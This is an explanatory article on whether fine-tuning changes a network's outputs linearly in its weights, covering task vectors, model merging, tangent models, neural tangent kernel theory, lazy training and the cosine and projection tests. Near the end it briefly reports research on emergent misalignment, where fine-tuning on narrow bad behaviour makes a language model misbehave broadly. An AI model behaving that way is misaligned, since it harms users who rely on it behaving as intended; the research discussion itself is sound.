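# Is fine-tuning approximately linear in a neural network's weights? The theory, the cosine and projection tests, and the limits

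## What does it mean for a fine-tuned network to be linear in its weights?

A neural network is a function that turns an input, such as an image or a passage of text, into an output through many layers of arithmetic. The adjustable numbers in that arithmetic are its weights, and a large language model has billions of them. Developers usually set the weights in two rounds. They pre-train the network on a huge, general collection of data, then fine-tune it by training a little further on something narrower, such as mathematics problems, Python code or translation. Fine-tuning usually changes the weights only slightly, and many methods assume that the network's outputs change in proportion to the change in weights. Researchers call this "linearity", but they use the word for at least four different claims, and a network can satisfy one but not another.

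### Weights, task vectors and merging

Suppose θ0 is the pre-trained weights, written as one long vector, and θ is the weights after fine-tuning. *Editing Models with Task Arithmetic* (Ilharco, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2022) introduced the term "task vector" for the difference τ = θ − θ0, which can be pictured as an arrow from the pre-trained model to the fine-tuned one. Weight interpolation means picking points along this arrow. The halfway point, for example, is θ0 + 0.5τ, a network that nobody trained.

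Task arithmetic also reverses arrows, and adds arrows from different tasks:

θ_merged = θ0 + α1τ1 + α2τ2 + … + αTτT

The coefficients α set how much of each task vector to add. With two tasks and both coefficients at one half, the result is the average of the two fine-tuned models' weights. Ilharco and colleagues tested adding task vectors on CLIP, an OpenAI model that matches images to text, using eight image-classification tasks. Adding two task vectors gave a single model that kept, on average, 98.9% of the accuracy of two separately fine-tuned models. Their best model built from all eight kept 91.2%.

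This is one form of model merging, which Song and Zheng (2026), in *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models*, define as combining the parameters of several networks into one without additional training. An ensemble instead runs every model and pools the predictions, so each added model requires more computation. For merging, the arrows must start from the same place, which confines all the tasks to one base model (*Platonic Task Arithmetic*, 2026). Song and Zheng explain that two networks trained separately can compute the same thing with their internal units in a different order, so averaging their weights number by number mixes unrelated units.

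Full fine-tuning produces a task vector with as many entries as the model has weights, which for GPT-3 is 175 billion. *LoRA* (Hu, Shen and colleagues, 2021) introduced low-rank adaptation, which freezes each chosen weight matrix W0 and trains only a correction BA, the product of a tall thin matrix B and a short wide matrix A. On GPT-3 this cut the number of trained parameters by a factor of up to 10,000. BA can be added into W0 after training, so a LoRA fine-tune also ends at θ0 + τ and everything below applies to it. Here "the weights" always means the combined matrix W0 + BA, so halving the correction means halving the product BA, not halving A and B separately, which would quarter it.

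### Which outputs?

Each layer of a network returns a list of numbers for a given input, and these are the layer's features. At the last layer of a classifier the features are the logits: raw scores, one per possible answer, which a function called softmax then turns into probabilities. A language model has one logit for each token (a word or piece of a word) that might come next. *Diff Mining* (2026) studies what a fine-tuned language model has learned by subtracting the original model's logits from the new model's, on the same text. That subtraction is an example of a feature delta:

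Δf(x) = f(x; θ) − f(x; θ0)

Here f(x; θ) stands for the features that a network with weights θ returns for the input x.

Whether a network is linear in its weights depends on which output is measured, because linear logits do not give linear probabilities. Suppose two classes tie before fine-tuning, and afterwards one leads by four logit units, so its probability rises from 50% to 98%. If the logits change in proportion to the change in weights, the lead halfway through that change is two units and the probability is 88%, whereas a straight line would give 74%. Accuracy is even less linear, since it changes only when one logit overtakes another, and then it jumps. Claims of linearity are therefore about features and logits, or sometimes log-probabilities, and a curve of benchmark scores, whether smooth or bumpy, is poor evidence for or against them.

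### Linear in the weights, not in the inputs

People often confuse linearity in the weights with other kinds of linearity. *Deep learning models might be secretly (almost) linear*, a forum post by beren, gathered circumstantial evidence that networks are close to linear internally. Some of it concerned weights (adding LoRAs together gives roughly the expected result), and some concerned features with the weights held fixed (linear probes can read concepts from them). One commenter asked what the linear function was supposed to act on: "Activations? Weights? Weight-changes-versus-initialization?" Another proposed comparing f(kx) with k·f(x) on ordinary images. That would have tested linearity in the inputs, which beren had not meant to claim and called clearly false.

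*Leveraging Submodule Linearity Enhances Task Arithmetic Performance in LLMs* (Dai, Hu and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes linearity in the inputs from linearity in the weights. A network is linear in its inputs if, for fixed weights, changing the input from x0 to x changes the output by C·(x − x0), where C depends on the weights. It is linear in its weights if, for a fixed input x, changing the weights from θ0 to θ changes the output by C·(θ − θ0), where C depends on θ0 and x.

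A function can be linear in its weights without being linear in its input, and vice versa. For example, w·x² is linear in w but not in x. A network of two layers, with one weight each and no nonlinearity between them, outputs w2·w1·x. This is linear in x but not in the weights taken together, because doubling both weights quadruples the output.

Linear mode connectivity, a related property that appears in many of the same papers, concerns the loss, the number that training tries to reduce. Two trained models have this property if the loss stays about as low along the straight line between their weights as it is at the ends. This can hold even when the features change quite nonlinearly along that line, so it does not show that the network is linear in its weights.

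### The Jacobian and the tangent model

Suppose a network has a single weight w and outputs w², and pre-training ends at w = 1, where the slope is 2. A first-order Taylor expansion approximates the output as the value at the starting point plus the slope times the step. If fine-tuning moves w to 1.1, the approximation is 1 + 2 × 0.1 = 1.2, and the true output is 1.21. If it moves w to 2, the approximation is 3, and the true output is 4.

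With many weights and many outputs, the slope becomes a matrix. *The Elements of Differentiable Programming* (2024), a textbook by Blondel and Roulet, defines the Jacobian as the table of partial derivatives, with one row per output and one column per weight. Each entry is the rate at which one output changes when one weight moves and the rest stay put. For a model with seven billion weights and 32,000 possible tokens, that is over 200 trillion entries for a single prediction, so nobody writes it down. What one usually wants is only the effect of one particular move τ, and that is the Jacobian-vector product:

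J(x; θ0)τ = the limit, as δ shrinks to 0, of [f(x; θ0 + δτ) − f(x; θ0)] / δ

The result has only one number per output. The survey *Automatic differentiation in machine learning* (2015) describes how software can compute it in one forward pass without forming the matrix.

Putting the pieces together gives the tangent model, also called the linearised model:

f_lin(x; θ0 + τ) = f(x; θ0) + J(x; θ0)τ

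Strictly speaking, this is affine because it has a constant term, but the standard term is "linear". The anchor is the set of weights at which the derivative is taken, here θ0.

If f is differentiable, the error of the tangent model shrinks faster than the step does as the step goes to zero. This limit does not determine how large the error is for the τ that a particular fine-tuning run produced. Every smooth network is approximately linear close enough to the anchor, so the question is whether fine-tuning stays close enough, and only measurement can answer that for a given network.

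### Four claims

*Tangent linearity* is the claim that the tangent model at θ0 predicts the fine-tuned model's outputs:

f(x; θ0 + τ) ≈ f(x; θ0) + J(x; θ0)τ

Ortiz-Jimenez, Favero and Frossard (2023), in *Task Arithmetic in the Tangent Space*, call this post-hoc linearization and treat it as a condition that must hold if fine-tuning took place in the linear regime described by neural tangent kernel theory.

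*Path linearity* is the claim that the outputs change in proportion as the weights travel straight from θ0 to the fine-tuned weights:

f(x; θ0 + ατ) ≈ f(x; θ0) + αΔf(x), for α between 0 and 1

This is what Dai and colleagues mean by linearity, and it doesn't involve a derivative. The Taylor version is better understood as a different conclusion, although they describe it in a footnote as the more rigorous one. Tangent linearity lets you predict the fine-tuned outputs from the derivative at the pretrained weights. Path linearity uses the fine-tuned outputs themselves, which are part of Δf, and describes only the outputs at weights between the pretrained and fine-tuned ones.

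*Additivity across tasks* is the claim that adding several task vectors adds their separate feature deltas:

f(x; θ0 + α1τ1 + … + αTτT) ≈ f(x; θ0) + α1Δf1(x) + … + αTΔfT(x)

*Trajectory linearity* is about training time. It says that after k training steps the weights are near θ0 + k·v for some fixed direction v, or that the outputs follow a straight line in k:

θ(k) ≈ θ0 + k·v, or f(x; θ(k)) ≈ f(x; θ0) + k·u(x)

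where u(x) is a fixed change per step for each input. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Linear Dynamics in the RLVR Training of Large Language Models*, report both patterns in reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a program can check. For most weights and most tokens, a straight line in the step count accounted for over 70% of the variation.

### How the claims relate

If a network were exactly affine in its weights, the tangent model would be correct everywhere, and tangent linearity, path linearity and additivity would all hold exactly. This follows from substituting f_lin into each formula. In *On the Emergence of Cross-Task Linearity in Pretraining-Finetuning Paradigm*, Zhou, Chen and colleagues (2024) conjecture that, after pre-training, networks act roughly as linear maps from weights to features.

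Even then, trajectory linearity would not follow. Gradient descent on a linear regression takes large steps early and small ones near the solution, so the weights don't change at a constant rate even though the model is exactly linear in them. We also can't infer how the outputs changed from a straight trajectory in the weights. But if the weights and outputs both change at a constant rate throughout training, then training moves the weights along the straight line from θ0 to θ, and path linearity holds.

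Path linearity and tangent linearity are more closely related, and easier to confuse. If path linearity holds exactly, the slope along the path is Δf everywhere, including at the start, so J(x; θ0)τ = Δf(x) and tangent linearity holds too. This determines the derivative only along τ. Approximate path linearity does not guarantee even this. Suppose an output rises from 0 to 1 along the path, with a slope of 3 for the first hundredth of the way and a constant slope just under 1 after that. The output never strays more than 0.02 from the straight line, so any plot of it would look linear, but extrapolating the tangent at the start gives a final value of 3.

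The reverse failure is also possible, where the tangent gives the correct endpoint but the wrong values in between. The curve α + 5α²(1 − α) has a slope of 1 at α = 0 and a value of 1 at α = 1, so the tangent at α = 0 gives the endpoint exactly. At α = 0.5, however, the curve is at 1.125 and the tangent is at 0.5.

If additivity holds for every choice of coefficients, it includes path linearity, because all but one of the coefficients can be zero. Dai and colleagues point out that path linearity for every model is necessary for this kind of additivity but does not guarantee it.

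A weaker version of additivity, checked only at full strength, can hold even when the paths are curved. For example, when a and b each go from 0 to 1, their separate effects on a² + b² add up exactly to the combined effect, although each follows a parabola. Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues build on a related idea, weight disentanglement, which a network has if each task vector changes the outputs only on its own task's inputs. They stress that these changes need not be linear in the weights. So a merge that works well is not by itself evidence that the network is linear.

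### A network with two weights

A function of two weights is enough to show how additivity fails. Let

f(a, b) = a + b + c·ab

with pre-trained weights θ0 = (0, 0) and some constant c. The product term is not a contrivance. In the two-layer stack from earlier, with both weights at 1 after pre-training and an input of 1, moving them by a and b gives (1 + a)(1 + b) = 1 + a + b + ab. That is this function with c = 1, plus a constant. Layers feed into one another, so their weights multiply.

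Fine-tuning on task A moves the weights to (1, 0), and fine-tuning on task B moves them to (0, 1). The output is exactly linear along both paths, with f(α, 0) = α and f(0, α) = α. The tangent model at θ0 is a + b, which matches the output of both fine-tuned models exactly. Neither output depends on c, so testing each model alone cannot detect it.

If the effects of the two task vectors were additive, adding both would give 1 + 1 = 2, but the true value is f(1, 1) = 2 + c. Averaging the two models' outputs gives 1, but averaging their weights gives f(½, ½) = 1 + c/4. The error falls from c to c/4 because it scales with the product of the two coefficients, which is one reason to expect small coefficients to be safer.

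| c | f(1, 1), where additivity predicts 2 | f(½, ½), where the average is 1 | Slope along b at (0, 0) | Slope along b at (1, 0) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 1 | +1 | +1 |
| 1 | 3 | 1.25 | +1 | +2 |
| −2 | 0 | 0.5 | +1 | −1 |

In the row for c = −2, the slope at the pre-trained weights gives the wrong sign for the effect of adding B's task vector to model A. The slope along b is 1 + c·a, which is +1 at the pre-trained weights θ0 and −1 at A's fine-tuned weights (1, 0). The slope at θ0 predicts that the output will rise by 1. It actually falls by 1, from f(1, 0) = 1 to f(1, 1) = 0, as the slope at (1, 0) predicts.

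### Who relies on the assumption

Merging is the most obvious case. *Command A* (2025), a technical report from the company Cohere, describes combining expert models by weighted averaging. Giving an expert more weight usually helped in its own domain, but the damage to other domains was much less predictable, so the team searched for good weights by trial and error. Removing a skill by subtraction relies on the same linear approximation. Ilharco and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-2 Large on toxic comments, subtracted the resulting task vector, and cut the share of toxic outputs from 4.8% to 0.8%. Other work tries to predict a change before making it. *Watch Where You Linearize* (Hidekel and Raviv, 2026) uses a single Jacobian-vector product to predict how a task vector will change another model's logits before merging. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) uses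 a first-order estimate at the original weights to predict where fine-tuning will move a model's outputs. The estimate did predict the movement, but an estimate made for one task predicted the other task's movement nearly as well.

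## Why would fine-tuning be close to linear?

The usual explanation for near-linearity is that fine-tuning changes the weights only slightly. How small the change must be depends on how sharply the network's function curves as the weights change. The theory mostly concerns the conditions under which the change is small enough, and almost all of it assumes a randomly initialised network rather than a pre-trained one.

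### The Taylor remainder

Take a single output f on a fixed input, and extend the Taylor expansion at θ0 by one term:

f(θ0 + τ) ≈ f(θ0) + g·τ + ½ τᵀHτ

Here g is the gradient (this output's row of the Jacobian) and H is the Hessian, the table of second derivatives. Each entry of H is the rate at which the slope along one weight changes as another weight changes. The quantity τᵀHτ is the curvature in the direction of τ, multiplied by the squared length of τ. The tangent model leaves out the terms after g·τ, so its error at the fine-tuned weights is about ½τᵀHτ.

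Now take two fine-tuned models with task vectors τ1 and τ2. Mix their weights in proportions α and 1 − α, and compare the output of the mixed network with the same mix of the two outputs. The constant terms cancel, and so do the gradient terms. Only the quadratic terms are left, and they collapse into one:

f(mixed weights) − mixed outputs ≈ −[α(1 − α)/2] · (τ1 − τ2)ᵀH(τ1 − τ2)

So the gap is α(1 − α)/2 times the curvature along the difference between the two weight vectors, times the squared length of that difference. It is zero at α = 0 and α = 1, and largest at α = 1/2, where the factor α(1 − α)/2 equals 1/8.

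Setting τ2 to zero gives the path from the pre-trained weights to one fine-tuned model. The largest gap on that path is ⅛τᵀHτ, a quarter of the tangent model's error at the endpoint. In the earlier example of w², the tangent at w = 1 was off by 1 at w = 2. At the midpoint, w = 1.5, the true value is 2.25 and the average of the two endpoint values is 2.5, a gap of 0.25. For this reason alone, path linearity will tend to look about four times better than tangent linearity on the same model.

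When both task vectors are added at full strength, their combined effect differs from the sum of their separate effects by τ1ᵀHτ2. In the two-weight network of the previous section, this error is exactly c. Tests of each model alone don't reveal it, because they measure τ1ᵀHτ1 and τ2ᵀHτ2, which are both zero in that network.

In the same example, halving the distance quarters the tangent's absolute error but only halves its error relative to the change in output. At w = 1.1 the error is 0.01, or 4.8% of the change, and at w = 1.05 it is 0.0025, or 2.4%. The relative error matters more, because a model that fine-tuning barely altered will have a tiny absolute error whether or not it is usefully linear. On an input where g·τ is near zero, the quadratic term can dominate even for a short step.

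### A bound from curvature and distance

Zhou and colleagues turned the two-model calculation into a theorem (their Theorem 5.1). If f is three times differentiable on an open convex region containing the weights, and the norm of its Hessian at θ0 is at most λmax, then

|f(αθ1 + (1 − α)θ2) − αf(θ1) − (1 − α)f(θ2)| ≤ [α(1 − α)λmax/2] · ‖θ1 − θ2‖² + E

where E is of the order of the cubed distances from θ0.

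The theorem assumes that f returns a single number, so for a layer with thousands of features it applies to one feature at a time. It also requires f to have three derivatives, which rules out networks built from ReLU, a common activation function with a kink at zero. The bound on the Hessian holds only at θ0, and the theorem gives no size for E, so the cubic terms aren't guaranteed to be small at the distances fine-tuning covers. λmax describes the most sharply curved direction, and θ1 − θ2 may point in a much flatter one, so the gap can be small even when the bound is large.

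To check the theorem, Zhou and colleagues fine-tuned pairs of ResNet-20 image classifiers on the CIFAR-10 dataset and measured the gap at α = 0.5. The models in each pair started from a shared checkpoint but used different training settings. A regression on the bound's leading term explained 90.3% of the variance in the gap, compared with 83.9% for squared distance alone and 78.2% for curvature alone. This is decent evidence that distance and curvature both matter, but it does not show that the bound is numerically close to the gap, because a regression can rescale the bound. In addition, f in this experiment was the loss, not a feature or a logit, and both models in a pair learned the same task.

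The theorem also doesn't establish that the tangent model is accurate. The gap depends on the difference between two fine-tuned models, so any movement they share drops out of the leading term. Both models could move far enough from θ0 to ruin the tangent model's predictions and still be close to each other. Zhou and colleagues explicitly depart from the hypothesis that fine-tuned models match their linearisation at θ0.

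### The neural tangent kernel

The bound doesn't explain why curvature or distance should be small. The best-known attempt to explain this starts with how one training step changes the network's outputs.

Suppose a network with one output is wrong by e on the training example x′, and the loss is half the squared error. Gradient descent with learning rate η moves the weights by −η·e·∇f(x′), where ∇f(x′) is the gradient of the output with respect to the weights. To first order, the output on some other input x then changes by

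−η·e·K(x, x′), where K(x, x′) = ∇f(x)·∇f(x′)

K is the neural tangent kernel (NTK), defined and analysed in *Neural Tangent Kernel* (Jacot, Gabriel and Hongler, 2018). It measures how much training on x′ changes the output on x. In an ordinary network, the gradients change as the weights do, so K changes too. If K stayed constant throughout training, the network's outputs would evolve exactly as the tangent model's do.

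Jacot and colleagues proved this for fully connected networks with independent Gaussian starting weights and a smooth activation function, in the limit where the number of units in every hidden layer grows to infinity. As the layers grow, the kernel at the start of training converges to a fixed kernel that depends only on the depth, the activation function and the variance of the starting weights. In the limit, the kernel then stays constant over any training period in which the total training signal remains bounded.

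A toy version shows why width helps. Take n pairs of weights, each pair a tiny two-layer stack, and let the output be

f = (a1b1 + a2b2 + … + anbn)/√n

with every weight drawn at random with variance 1. The gradient has a length of about √2 whatever n is, so raising the output by 1 takes a step of length about 0.7. The Hessian's norm is 1/√n. The quadratic term is therefore at most 1/(4√n), which is 2.5% of the change in output for 100 pairs and 0.25% for 10,000. Many weights share the work, each moves very little, and the products of those movements become negligible. Jacot and colleagues make the same observation about hidden units: each one changes less as the width grows, but their collective change remains significant.

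Lee, Xiao and colleagues (2019) showed in *Wide Neural Networks of Any Depth Evolve as Linear Models* that an infinitely wide network behaves throughout training like its first-order Taylor expansion around the initial weights. The result is exact only in the infinite-width limit, but they also found excellent agreement between networks of practical size and their linear approximations, across several architectures, optimisers and loss functions.

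### Laziness without width

Width turns out to be one route to this behaviour among several. Chizat, Oyallon and Bach (2018), in *On Lazy Training in Differentiable Programming*, gave the name "lazy training" to any case where a model's training path stays close to its tangent model's path until training stops. Their criterion for the squared loss is that

κ = (distance from the target outputs) × (size of the second derivative) / (size of the first derivative)²

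is much less than 1, with everything measured at the starting weights.

Let R be the distance between the current outputs and the target outputs, J the size of the first derivative, and H the size of the second. To close the distance, the weights must move by about R/J. Over that step, the first derivative changes by about HR/J. Dividing by J gives HR/J², which is κ, so κ estimates the fraction by which the derivative will have changed by the time the model fits its data.

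Suppose we multiply the model's output by a large number s, with the output starting at zero so that R stays the same. Both derivatives grow by a factor of s, so κ falls by a factor of s. The weights then move very little, because a tiny change in them produces a large change in output. This works for essentially any smooth parametric model. Chizat and colleagues proved that, over a fixed training time, the distance the weights move and the difference between the model's outputs and the tangent model's are both of order 1/s.

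Widening a network can also reduce the ratio κ, but only with the right scaling. In a two-layer network with m hidden units, dividing the summed output by √m makes training lazy as m grows. With division by m instead, the argument no longer shows that κ approaches zero, and the network can keep learning nonlinearly at any width.

Chizat and colleagues did not think laziness was desirable. They trained widened image classifiers on CIFAR-10 in the ordinary way and again in the lazy regime:

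| Network | Test accuracy, ordinary training | Test accuracy, lazy training |
|---|---|---|
| VGG-11, widened | 89.7% | 61.7% |
| ResNet-18, widened | 91.0% | 56.7% |

The lazy networks did worse than a linear classifier on random features, a much simpler method that reached 84.2%. Lazy training from a random start evidently misses most of what makes deep networks good. But this result applies to training from scratch, where the tangent model's only features are gradients computed at random weights.

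### Why a pre-trained start is a different case

The theorems about width rely on independent random weights, because averaging over many independent units makes the kernel predictable. Pre-training removes that independence and changes J and H in ways that no formula describes, so the proofs don't apply to pre-trained networks.

There are still reasons to expect fine-tuning to be lazier than pre-training. The first is that R in κ should be smaller, because a pre-trained model is already roughly right on many tasks and has less distance to close. That would make fine-tuning more linear when the new task resembles the old one, and less linear when it requires very different behaviour.

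Zhou and colleagues have some evidence for this from ResNet-18 classifiers trained on separate subsets of ImageNet classes. As they replaced more of the fine-tuning images with pre-training images, the features of the averaged weights came closer to the average of the features. This replacement also makes the two fine-tuning tasks more alike, but that probably doesn't explain the result, because swapping images between the two tasks made little difference. In a separate experiment on CIFAR-100, longer pre-training also brought the features closer together. The length of fine-tuning mattered less, which is hard to explain by distance alone unless the weights moved mostly early in fine-tuning.

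The second reason is that pre-training may bring the network to weights where its gradients are more useful and more stable. Fort, Dziugaite and colleagues (2020), in *Deep learning versus kernel learning*, tested this within single training runs. They trained a ResNet-20 normally for some number of epochs (passes through the data), then froze its gradients and trained only the tangent model. Starting the linearised training after three or four epochs, rather than at initialisation, cut the final error by at least a factor of three. Starting it after 30 to 90 of the 200 epochs essentially matched the error of full training.

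The kernel changed rapidly during the first few epochs and then more slowly, but never stopped changing. Fort and colleagues also trained pairs of copies that branched off from a single run. The tangent plane approximately predicted the test error in the region around the copies when they branched late, but not when they branched early.

They also isolated the effect of the learning rate. After the first few epochs, linearised training did about as well as nonlinear training at a very low learning rate, so most of full training's remaining advantage came from its larger steps. Fine-tuning usually uses a lower learning rate than pre-training, which gives some support to the idea that it is close to linear.

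This is probably the best experimental evidence that a trained starting point helps, but it does not show that fine-tuning is close to linear. The networks were small and continued training on the same data. Models with similar accuracy can also have different outputs. Finally, the linearised model was trained to its own weights, whereas tangent linearity requires the tangent model to predict the network's outputs at the weights that ordinary fine-tuning reached.

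### Extending the theory to pre-trained transformers

Sun and Raskutti (2026), in *A Theoretical Framework for LLM Fine-Tuning Using Early Stopping for Non-Random Initialization*, offer a proof that fine-tuning is approximately linear for wide transformers, the architecture behind language models, when they are trained on a regression task from pre-trained weights. Their Lemma 1 states that the fine-tuned network equals its tangent model at the pre-trained weights plus an error of order 1/√width, ignoring logarithmic factors. They also show that the kernel changes by no more than that order during fine-tuning. Unlike an earlier kernel analysis by Malladi and colleagues, theirs does not need to assume that the gradient on the new task vanishes as the width grows.

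It needs other assumptions. The learning rate must shrink in proportion to the width, the kernel matrix on the fine-tuning data must have full rank, and attention scores are smaller than in standard transformers because the model divides them by the dimension instead of its square root. The most important assumption is about pre-training, and it comes in three steps:

1. Pre-training starts from random Gaussian weights, and the pre-trained weights end up within a distance of order 1/√width of them.
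2. Anything close to the pre-trained weights is therefore also close to the random ones, in a slightly larger ball.
3. The Jacobian changes slowly throughout that ball, by the older style of argument, so it changes slowly during fine-tuning.

The proof treats pre-training as lazy too. But Fort and colleagues found that the kernel in their networks changed rapidly and improved greatly in the first few epochs, and Chizat and colleagues found that image classifiers trained lazily perform badly. It would be strange for a language model's weights to stay close to their random starting values throughout pre-training. The theorem shows that a non-random start is compatible with linearity, but its assumption about pre-training probably doesn't hold for real models.

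The rate doesn't give a usable number either, because the constant in front of it is unknown. GPT-Neo-1.3B, the language model in Sun and Raskutti's experiments, has a width of 2,048, for which 1/√width is about 2%. The experiments tested a consequence of the kernel theory, that a task should need fewer examples when the eigenvalues of its kernel matrix fall off faster, but did not measure the linearisation error. The predicted ranking held among three regression tasks and among three classification tasks, although the top two regression tasks had decay rates within each other's error margins.

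People who build methods on the approximation seem to know how well it is supported. In *Curvature-Guided LoRA*, Zheng and Proutiere (2026) choose LoRA's starting matrices so that its predictions will match those of full fine-tuning, according to the tangent model. They cite proofs for infinitely wide networks with random starting weights, but only empirical support for pre-trained language models. Their method beat other LoRA variants on standard language benchmarks, though a method can succeed even if the approximation is fairly rough.

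### What near-linearity would imply

Even when fine-tuning is close to linear, it can change a model's outputs on examples it doesn't train on. By the kernel formula, training on x′ changes the output on x unless the gradients at x and x′ are orthogonal. In the model f = w1x1 + w2x2, for example, the gradient with respect to the weights is the input. Fine-tuning on the input (1, 0) to raise its output by 1 adds 1 to w1. This raises the output on (0.6, 0.8) by 0.6 but doesn't change the output on (0, 1), which is orthogonal to (1, 0).

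Awasthi, Gupta and colleagues, in *Local Edits, Global Spillover*, call such changes "fine-tuning spillover" and prove a lower bound on them. They assume squared loss, few fine-tuning examples and a Jacobian that changes slowly. During lazy fine-tuning the weights move almost entirely within the span of the gradients at the fine-tuning examples, which they call the fine-tuning tangent space. Then:

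mean squared spillover ≥ constant × (γ · r / σ)²

Here r is the size of the correction needed on the examples, and σ is the most that the outputs on those examples can change per unit of weight movement. So r/σ is roughly the shortest distance the weights must move to make the correction. The overlap γ is the smallest root-mean-square change in the other outputs that a unit step within the tangent space can cause. If γ is above zero, every step within that space changes the other outputs.

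So keeping the weights close to θ0 doesn't prevent spillover as long as the model still learns the correction. In an experiment with one attention layer and a small network on top, a penalty on weight movement made the weights move much less, but large overlap still produced large spillover.

Awasthi and colleagues reuse the remainder argument to prove that the tangent model's mean squared error is at most (β²/3)·‖τ‖⁴, where β bounds how fast the Jacobian changes. The squared change in output scales with ‖τ‖², so for a short enough step τ, the linear part of the change is larger than the error, and the spillover it predicts does occur.

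Their experiments also test whether inputs far from the fine-tuning data are safe from spillover. When they gave the other inputs a larger variance, which put them further away on average, spillover grew. Part of this increase is expected, because larger inputs tend to have larger gradients, but the result still refutes the idea that distance between inputs is enough protection. They suggest that spillover could explain emergent misalignment, in which fine-tuning a language model on narrow bad behaviour makes it misbehave broadly, but this remains a conjecture because they tested only small models on synthetic data. The bound also weakens as the number of fine-tuning examples grows, since γ depends on the least disruptive direction and more examples provide more directions.

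### Real curvature and real distance

These results don't establish how linear a particular fine-tune is, because that depends on the curvature along its own τ and on how far the weights moved. Fine-tuning can mean a few hundred steps on a style of answer or weeks of training on a new language, and the theory gives no reason to expect both to move the weights the same distance. Penalising the distance during training can force it to be small, as in theorems by Afzal and colleagues, but most fine-tuning includes no such penalty.

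The curvature is less of an obstacle than it looks. For a model with seven billion weights the full Hessian would have about 5 × 10¹⁹ entries for each output, but one never needs it. To second order,

τᵀHτ ≈ 4 · [f(θ0 + τ) − 2f(θ0 + ½τ) + f(θ0)]

so running the network at three sets of weights is enough to estimate the curvature term for every output at once.

A Jacobian-vector product gives a second estimate of τᵀHτ, because the tangent model's error at the fine-tuned weights should be ½τᵀHτ. If the quadratic approximation holds, the two estimates agree, and the tangent model's error is four times the gap at the midpoint. If they disagree badly, the cubic and higher terms matter, and the theorems that bound only the second derivative at θ0 are of little use here. In the previous section's example, where the output rose steeply at first and then steadily, the tangent model's error was about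 100 times the largest gap along the path.

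## How do the cosine and projection tests work, and what can they miss?

Much of the evidence on linearity comes from tests that need no derivatives. A researcher constructs weights without training, such as the average of two fine-tuned models' weights, runs the network with them, and compares its features with the features that linearity predicts. Both sets of features are long vectors, which can differ in direction and length. The cosine test compares their directions, and the projection coefficient mostly compares their lengths. Both tests take little compute but are easy to misread.

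### The raw-feature cosine

Zhou, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *Going Beyond Linear Mode Connectivity*, introduced the cosine test. They were studying pairs of image classifiers with linear mode connectivity, the low-loss property from the first section. They wanted to know what happened to the features inside the network along the line between the two sets of weights, and they defined a property called layerwise linear feature connectivity (LLFC). Two networks with weights θA and θB have this property if, at every layer and for every α between 0 and 1, some positive number c satisfies

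c · f(x; αθA + (1 − α)θB) = αf(x; θA) + (1 − α)f(x; θB)

So the features of the mixed network only have to be proportional to the mix of the two networks' features. At the last layer of a classifier, the factor c doesn't affect the predicted class, because multiplying every logit by the same positive number doesn't change which one is largest. LLFC therefore keeps the error low. If both networks classify an input correctly, the right class has the largest logit in each, and so also in any mix. The mixed network can only be wrong where at least one of the originals is wrong, so if each original has an error rate of at most ε, the mixed network's error rate is at most 2ε.

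Zhou and colleagues chose the factor c because it described their measurements much better than alternatives such as an added error term. They found that c was usually close to 1.

For one layer, the test goes as follows:

1. Choose α (they used 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75), run the network with weights θα = αθA + (1 − α)θB on a test input x, and record the layer's features.
2. Run the two trained networks on the same input and mix their features in the same proportions.
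3. Compute the cosine between the two results, cos[f(x; θα), αf(x; θA) + (1 − α)f(x; θB)].
4. Compute a baseline, cos[f(x; θA), f(x; θB)].
5. Average 1 − cosine over the test set, for the test and for the baseline, and compare the two averages.

The cosine of two vectors u and v is u·v/(‖u‖‖v‖). It is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. A good result in step 5 is a test value near 0 and a baseline well above it. The baseline helps catch trivial passes, because if the two trained networks have almost the same features, the mixed network will probably match them whether or not anything is linear.

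The 2023 experiments also included a negative control, which showed that networks can fail the test. Two networks trained independently, without linear mode connectivity, gave much larger values of 1 − cosine at α = 0.5 than connected pairs did.

*Going Beyond Neural Network Feature Similarity* (2023), which appeared three months later, defines LLFC as exact equality, without the factor c. The cosine test doesn't measure length, so it can't distinguish the two definitions.

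### The projection coefficient

Cross-task linearity (CTL), the 2024 version, also requires the features to be approximately equal, and it covers models fine-tuned on different tasks. Zhou and colleagues kept the cosine test for it and added a second number. If a is the vector of actual features and p is the prediction, the projection coefficient is

c = ‖a‖ cos(a, p) / ‖p‖ = a·p / ‖p‖²

Geometrically, the coefficient c is how far along p a perpendicular from the tip of a lands, as a fraction of p's length. This c differs from the factor in the definition of LLFC, although both are 1 when the features match exactly. They computed c for every test input from both tasks and plotted the distribution.

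They also adapted the test to other kinds of merging. For models fine-tuned on one task and merged by averaging their weights, they compared the merged model's features with the average of the separate models' features. The baseline is the mean cosine between the merged model's features and those of each separate model. This baseline is stricter because the merged model should lie between the separate models, and so be closer to each of them than they are to one another.

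For adding two task vectors, they tested whether

f(x; θ0 + λ(τ1 + τ2)) ≈ ½f(x; θ0 + 2λτ1) + ½f(x; θ0 + 2λτ2)

and for subtracting one, whether the pre-trained model's features are halfway between those at θ0 + λτ and θ0 − λτ. The subtraction test is a three-point curvature estimate like the one in the previous section, but centred on θ0.

The addition test is weaker than it looks because it checks the midpoint of a line between two models, and that line normally doesn't pass through θ0. For example, suppose a network has two weights, f(a, b) = a + (a + b)², and starts from (0, 0), where the output is 0. Fine-tuning on one task moves the weights to (1, 0), where the output is 2, and fine-tuning on the other moves them to (0, 1), where it is 1. The output is linear along the line between the two models, so at the midpoint it is 1.5, exactly their average. But adding both task vectors at full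 strength gives f(1, 1) = 5, whereas additivity across tasks predicts 2 + 1 = 3. The test misses this because the only nonlinear term, (a + b)², equals 1 everywhere on the line between the models. Passing the test therefore supports averaging these two models, but is much weaker evidence for adding their task vectors at full strength.

### Subtracting the pre-trained features

Dai and colleagues moved the tests from features to feature deltas. For task vectors τ1 to τT with coefficients α1 to αT, the two vectors to compare are

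actual: a = f(x; θ0 + α1τ1 + … + αTτT) − f(x; θ0)

predicted: p = α1Δf1(x) + … + αTΔfT(x)

The delta cosine is cos(a, p), and the projection coefficient is a·p/‖p‖² as before. They then averaged the coefficient over inputs and gave a name to its distance from 1:

projection distance = |1 − average over x of (a·p / ‖p‖²)|

This measure tests path linearity when applied to a single task vector, and additivity across tasks when applied to several. Dai and colleagues credit it to the 2024 paper on CTL, but that paper's calculation doesn't subtract the pre-trained features, which matters a great deal.

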